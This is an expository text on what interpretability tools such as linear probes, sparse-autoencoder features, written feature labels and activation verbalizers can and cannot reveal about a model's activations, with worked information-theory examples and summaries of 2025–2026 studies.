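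| Structural description | A formula that turns the parts of the input into a vector | No, from the input |
| Written feature label | A language model reads texts that activate a feature and names what they share | No, from many texts |
| Verbalizer's answer | A second language model receives the activations and a question | From A, the question and the second model's fixed weights |

For the first three descriptions, the data processing inequality guarantees that I(Y;Â) is at most I(Y;A). Researchers use other inputs to choose the directions, thresholds and features, but the inequality still holds if they fix these choices before testing, as they do with a probe's weights.

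Principal component analysis ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, but a high-variance direction may carry little information about a label. If the direction with the most variance is unrelated to Y and a direction with much less variance determines Y, a description that keeps only the first component loses all information about Y. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) describes a milder case, where a pattern related to the quality and brightness of the recorded events appeared in the tenth component. Keeping only the first five components would have removed that one.

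The encoder of a sparse autoencoder turns the activations into features, of which perhaps 32 out of 16,384 are active for a given token. The decoder multiplies each active feature by a learned vector and adds the results to reconstruct the activations. The reconstruction is usually imperfect, so some information may be lost.

### One feature with three levels

Suppose a feature is at level 0 for 50% of inputs, level 1 for 30% and level 2 for 20%. A property Y is present in 10% of the inputs at each of levels 0 and 1, and in 90% of those at level 2. The most accurate rule for predicting Y from the level is to answer "present" only at level 2, which is right 90% of the time. The levels carry 0.36 bits of information about Y, whose entropy is 0.83 bits.

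An on/off code records only whether the feature is active, so it merges levels 1 and 2. The property is present in 10% of the "off" inputs and 42% of the "on" inputs. Since both figures are below half, the most accurate decoder of the code always answers "absent". It is right 74% of the time, no better than a decoder that ignores the feature, even though the code carries 0.10 bits of information about the property.

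Now suppose a researcher trains a logistic probe on this code, with off as 0 and on as 1, and runs it on the original levels. The fitted log-odds are −2.20 for off and −0.32 for on, so each step up adds 1.87:

| Level | Log-odds | Probe's probability | True probability | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.20 | 10% | 10% | Absent |
| 1 | −0.32 | 42% | 10% | Absent |
| 2 | +1.55 | 83% | 90% | Present |

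The probe's training data contained no 2s, but the probe scores 90% on the levels. The only distinction that matters is between level 2 and the other two, and the probe's answers make it, so those answers convey all 0.36 bits. Its probabilities, taken as stated, give only 0.24 bits, mainly because they are underconfident at level 1. This is mismatched use, where the limit is the information in the levels rather than in the code.

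The code establishes only that the feature carries at least 0.10 bits about the property. A different on/off code, with its threshold between levels 1 and 2, would have kept all 0.36 bits. From the first code alone, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the feature is useless for predicting the property, because the best accuracy is no better than the baseline. They might also wrongly conclude that a later part of the network, or a probe trained on on/off records, could get at most 0.10 bits from the feature.

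The probe succeeds because the property happens to be more likely at the higher level. If the property were present in 90% of inputs at level 1 and 10% of inputs at levels 0 and 2, the same procedure would produce a probe that predicts "present" at both active levels. It would be right 74% of the time on both the code and the levels, although the best rule for the levels would still be right 90% of the time.

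### Sparse-autoencoder features against raw activations

Features can't add information to the activations, but they might make a probe easier to train. If one feature corresponds to the property, a probe needs few examples to find it and is less likely to fit accidental patterns. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline made the front page. They used activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, at the last token. For the feature probes, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these with probes trained on the raw activations, ranging from logistic regression to small neural networks.

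For each task, the researchers picked the probe with the best validation score, once with the feature probes among the candidates and once without. A feature probe had the best validation score in 14 of the 113 tasks, but including the feature probes slightly lowered the average test score. The feature probes also didn't help on average when the researchers reduced the training data, unbalanced the classes or corrupted some labels.

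An earlier study had reported a small advantage for features over raw activations. It took each feature's maximum over all the tokens of a prompt. That maximum is not a function of the last token's activations and can carry information they lack, so a comparison with a last-token probe doesn't test the features alone. Kantamneni and colleagues found that feature probes at the last token beat raw-activation probes in only 2.2% of data sets. Taking the maximum over tokens raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the raw-activation probes could also use every token.

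Google DeepMind's interpretability team expected autoencoder features to help most on unfamiliar inputs. In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe probes that detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, some with jailbreaks (text meant to get round a model's refusals) absent from the training data. A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes on several features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

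Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment tests whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on few concepts, not how well the features describe the activations. That may be false for any kind of model, since even with a perfect, complete list of concepts, a probe restricted to a few of them might not generalize better than one that uses everything. One of the post's contributors replied that slightly worse scores would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggests that the features are not the right concepts. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that harmful intent could also be a mixture of many concepts, in which case no small set of features would capture it.

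Researchers know the true concepts in artificial data, so they can rule out this explanation there. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates activations from a known set of features and tests whether a probe or an autoencoder can detect when each is active. It measures detection with F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found. Linear probes on the activations averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, while the best autoencoder reached about 0.88. The autoencoder therefore missed concepts that were present and linearly readable. The probes had the advantage of training on the correct labels, which the autoencoder never received.

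Newer autoencoders have only partly closed the gap. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) presents a design that beat the available alternatives on SAEBench, a standard set of tests, but improved only slightly on the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues.

### Lost information and rearranged information

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. Compared with probes on the original activations, AUROC was 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. They conclude that the autoencoder discards relevant information. It may do so, but the probe's weights came from familiar prompts, where almost nothing was missing, and these weights may be wrong for reconstructions of unfamiliar prompts. Training a new probe on the unfamiliar reconstructions would help distinguish the two explanations, because a high score would show that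 the information is still there.

Changing how activations are described can lower a probe's score without losing any information about the label. Suppose two independent features are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the first is the label. A probe on the first feature alone is always right. Suppose the features are then replaced with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, which amounts to rotating them by 45 degrees. Half the time the sum is zero, and both labels are equally likely. The rest of the time the sum determines the label, so a probe on the sum alone is right 75% of the time and recovers half a bit of information about the label. The same is true of the difference. A linear probe on both can add them together and recover the full bit.

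*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) makes this point for autoencoders in general. Rotating the features and adjusting the decoder to match leaves every reconstruction the same, and a linear probe on all the features can still make the same predictions. A probe on only a few features may not be able to, so an autoencoder can reconstruct well without concentrating a property in any one feature. The neutrino network seems to be a real example. A linear probe on its 256 activations predicted errors in the estimated direction of a particle with an AUROC of 0.925, although no single feature passed the researchers' tests for those errors.

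Reconstruction error doesn't measure information either. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, gives an example with two inputs whose activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). One reconstruction changes the first activation to (1.5, 0), and another changes the second to (0, 1.5). Both have a squared error of 0.25 and one active feature per input. But when a linear probe has a weight penalty, the two reconstructions alter its predictions for different labels, so which one is better depends on the label. Neither loses any Shannon information, since the two inputs remain distinct.

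Deshpande also trained autoencoders on GPT-2 with an extra penalty for changing what such probes would predict. In three pairs of runs, the penalty reduced these changes by 10.6% to 11.4% compared with ordinary training, without increasing reconstruction error. But in a test on another model, probes on a few features did no better with the penalty than without it. The method preserved more of what a linear probe could read from the whole reconstruction, but it did not produce cleaner features.

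Processing can also make information easier to read. Suppose one unit stores two concepts that never occur together. The first concept adds 1 to the unit and the second adds 2, so the unit's value is 0, 1 or 2. Each concept has a linear effect on the unit, but no single threshold can detect the first one, because its value lies between the other two. A decoder that maps 1 to the first concept and 2 to the second can identify both.

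Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that language models pack concepts together in this way, so that information can be linearly represented without being linearly accessible. With a million concepts, 100 of them active at once, they estimate that a nonlinear method needs about 920 activations to recover the active ones and a linear method about 20,000. A typical layer has around 4,000. They therefore tried sparse coding, which searches separately for each input for a small set of dictionary entries that add up to its activations. An ordinary autoencoder estimates the set in a single step. These are the average accuracies of logistic probes on eight text-classification tasks:

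| What the probe receives | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Features from sparse coding | 92.38% | 95.79% |

Sparse coding uses only the activations and a fixed dictionary, so it can't have added information about the labels. If its small advantage of 0.17 points is real, its features must be easier for the probe to use than the raw activations. For Pythia, the advantage is about as large as the uncertainty in the raw-activation score.

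The advantage was larger on artificial data, where the test inputs contained combinations of concepts that never occurred together in training. With up to 500 concepts, sparse coding with a learned dictionary scored 92%, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the activations. With many more concepts, it scored lower than the linear probe. Sparse coding with the true dictionary scored about 97% regardless of the number of concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues then kept the autoencoder's dictionary and replaced only its encoder with the slower search, but this did not meaningfully improve the results. The main obstacle was therefore the dictionary, and the activations contained the information throughout.

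### Smaller and larger dictionaries

A smaller dictionary made by deleting features from a larger one can't carry more information than the larger one. But researchers usually train the two separately. Each is then a function of the activations, but the smaller is seldom a function of the larger, so the data processing inequality doesn't determine which carries more information. The same was true of the 10- and 15-millisecond time bins.

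For example, suppose the activations have four equally likely patterns, a, b, c and d, and the label is 1 for a and b. A dictionary with one on/off feature, active for a and b, carries the full bit about the label. A dictionary with two features might have one active for a and c and another active only for b. This larger dictionary carries more information about the input, 1.5 bits instead of 1, but only half a bit about the label, because it can't separate a from c.

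The capacity of a coarse description rarely limits a probe. With 16,384 features and exactly 32 active, there are about 2 to the power of 330 possible on/off patterns, so an on/off record of the whole dictionary can hold up to about 330 bits, while a yes-or-no label needs at most one. Kantamneni and colleagues tried dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and a million features and found that size had little effect on how well probes performed. Probes did better when they used more features and when the autoencoder allowed more features to be active at once.

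A larger dictionary is also more likely to contain a single feature that fits a label. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions that had some main components set at random and left untrained. The best single features from the partly random versions predicted concepts about as accurately as those from the fully trained ones. The paper concludes that dictionary size alone can inflate these scores, because among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

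Such a score is still a valid lower bound on the information in the activations when measured on fresh examples, even if the feature's weights are random. But it can't show that the network learned the concept during training.

### Probes built from a description

Some researchers build a probe from a theory of how activations are organized and then run it on real activations. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, start from the idea that a network stores pairs of a role and a filler. In the sequence 2, 1, 7, for example, the filler 2 has the role "first". Each role r and filler f has its own vector. The theory multiplies every entry of f by every entry of r, adds up the resulting tables for all the pairs, and converts the sum into predicted activations:

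Â = W vec(f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + …) + b

Here "vec" means writing a table of numbers as one long list. Zhang and McCoy fit the vectors, W and b so that Â is as close as possible to the network's activations. To build a probe for the second position, they approximately reverse W, extract the filler attached to the role "second", and compare it with the known filler vectors. These steps are all linear, so they combine into an ordinary linear probe whose weights come from the theory instead of from labelled activations.

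This is also a mismatched use, but here Â comes from the input sequence, not from the activations. The data processing inequality therefore doesn't prevent Â from carrying more information about Y than A does, although I(Y;A) still limits the probe's predictions.

Zhang and McCoy tested the method on small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, trained to copy or reverse sequences of six tokens from a vocabulary of 20. They compared constructed and trained probes for each position, in three types of network and both tasks. The trained probe was more accurate in 26 of the 36 comparisons, the constructed one in 4, and 6 were ties. Here are some of the results:

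| Network, task and position | Trained probe | Constructed probe |
|---|---|---|
| RNN, reversing, 1 | 100% | 98.7% |
| GRU, reversing, 1 | 58.7% | 57.3% |
| LSTM, copying, 5 | 85.1% | 71.7% |
| LSTM, reversing, 1 | 65.9% | 75.6% |

The last row could mean that training missed a better linear rule, or that the constructed probe had access to more information than the trained probes. An LSTM has two internal states, and the theory was fitted to both together, while the paper describes the trained probes as reading the hidden state. Three of the constructed probe's four wins were in LSTMs, and the fourth was by less than a tenth of a point.

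The second row shows that low probe accuracy can reveal little about how much information the activations carry. The network in that row reversed every test sequence correctly from its final encoder state alone, so the state must carry practically all of the 4.32 bits about the first token. By Fano's inequality, the trained linear probe's 58.7% accuracy would guarantee only about 1.6 bits.

Zhang and McCoy also built probes for the subject, verb and object of simple sentences in three language models, including GPT-OSS-20B, and these largely matched trained probes. The theory explained more than 60% of the variation in the models' activations. A description can therefore omit much of the variation and still give a nearly correct rule for some properties.

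Saurez and colleagues take a probe's weights from an even simpler description, the activations for a single word. A probe can then use the direction for "France" to classify "the country of the Eiffel Tower". For each attention head in LLaMA3-8B, they compared these directions with the average activations of each class's phrases. On four data sets, the word's direction was closer to the average for its own class than to those for other classes in 86% to 98% of the heads. A probe built from words is therefore likely to work on phrases, but this result doesn't limit what a probe trained on the phrases could extract.

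### Written feature labels

A language model usually writes a feature's label after reading examples of text on which the feature is active. The label is the same for every input, so on its own it carries no information about any particular one. That information is in the feature's value, and a bad label does not reduce it.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989 but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone searching the labels for Italy would have missed it and might have decided that the model lacked the concept. The opposite mistake would be to decide that a model has a concept because one of its features predicts it. A feature that was active mainly on punctuation still carried information about authorship in one data set, where it distinguished AI-written from human text with an AUROC of 0.82 because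 the AI texts more often ended in a full stop.

A label can also be too broad, as "living room" would be for another feature. This feature detected the phrase with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but it was not active on the French translation, and its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts.

Researchers often check feature labels by having a language model use them to predict how active each feature will be on new text. Smith and colleagues point out that averaging these scores over all features can mislead. They imagine a dictionary in which most features detect specific word pairs, while a small group of constantly active, uninterpretable features does all the reconstruction. The average score would be excellent, even though the labels would explain almost nothing of what the dictionary does. They recommend also weighting each feature's score by how often the feature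 is active.

### Models that put activations into words

A verbalizer is a language model that receives another model's activations and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Patchscopes inserts the activations from one token position into a model's forward pass, usually without extra training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the activations from every position of a layer and trains the verbalizer to answer questions about them.

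These methods obey the data processing inequality because, with fixed weights and a fixed question, the verbalizer's answer depends on the input only through the activations. But the verbalizer's weights also store a great deal of information about the world. If the activations identify the prompt as being about Japan, the verbalizer can answer "yen" whether or not the first model has stored Japan's currency. The correct answer shows that the activations carry enough information to determine the currency, but the link between country and currency may come from the verbalizer's weights.

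Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether verbalizers reveal anything that one couldn't learn from the prompt. They used questions from earlier evaluations, such as the currency of a country or the sport of an athlete, and added a control in which an ordinary model received the prompt's text and no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT and the control each averaged 64% correct over six kinds of question, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral 8B, LIT averaged 61%, Patchscopes 27% and the control 68%. A high score on these questions therefore doesn't require access to the model's internal state.

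They also tested whether a verbalizer could succeed by reconstructing the prompt. They trained a separate model to reconstruct prompts from layer-15 activations, then gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary Llama model. With activations from every position, this procedure averaged 64%, the same as LIT. Reconstructing the prompt is therefore enough to reach LIT's score, although the experiment doesn't prove that LIT works this way.

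When Ministral was the LIT verbalizer for Llama's activations, the average score dropped to about 8%. A Llama verbalizer got 64% from the same activations, so the low score was due to the verbalizer rather than a lack of information in the activations.

For a deterministic network with fixed weights, activations can't contain information about a label beyond what the prompt contains: I(Y;A|X) = 0. To find out whether a verbalizer reads something specific to the model, researchers need a property that can change while the prompt stays the same. Li and colleagues did this by training models on facts about imaginary people, such as their country and favourite food, and then putting questions about those facts to a verbalizer that had never learned them. In the first set, the facts fitted stereotypes associated with the names. In the second, they shuffled the facts among the people. In the third,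 they invented both the names and the facts. Averaged over six questions, the results for Llama were:

| What the first model had learned | Patchscopes | LIT | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that fit the names | 23% | 33% | 15% |
| Shuffled facts | 12% | 4% | 1% |
| Invented names and facts | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the first model had learned the shuffled facts, the verbalizer's answers matched the original, stereotyped facts better than the shuffled ones. It apparently based its answers on the names. A verbalizer that had never encountered an invented food might be unable to name it, so the zeros in the last row don't show that the activations lacked the invented facts.

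Li and colleagues then trained the verbalizer on invented facts too, using a version with at most ten possible answers per question. When both models had learned the facts, Patchscopes averaged 35% and LIT 24%. When only the verbalizer had learned them, Patchscopes averaged 37% and LIT 27%. The verbalizers therefore did no better with activations from a model that knew the facts than with activations from one that didn't. Guessing among so few answers may account for part of these scores, and Patchscopes has an extra advantage because it produces one output per layer and is marked correct if any of them contains the answer.

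Li and colleagues suggest a more direct test using prompts that the two models answer differently. If the verbalizer gives its own answer when it receives the text but the first model's answer when it receives the activations, it is probably reading something that the first model added.
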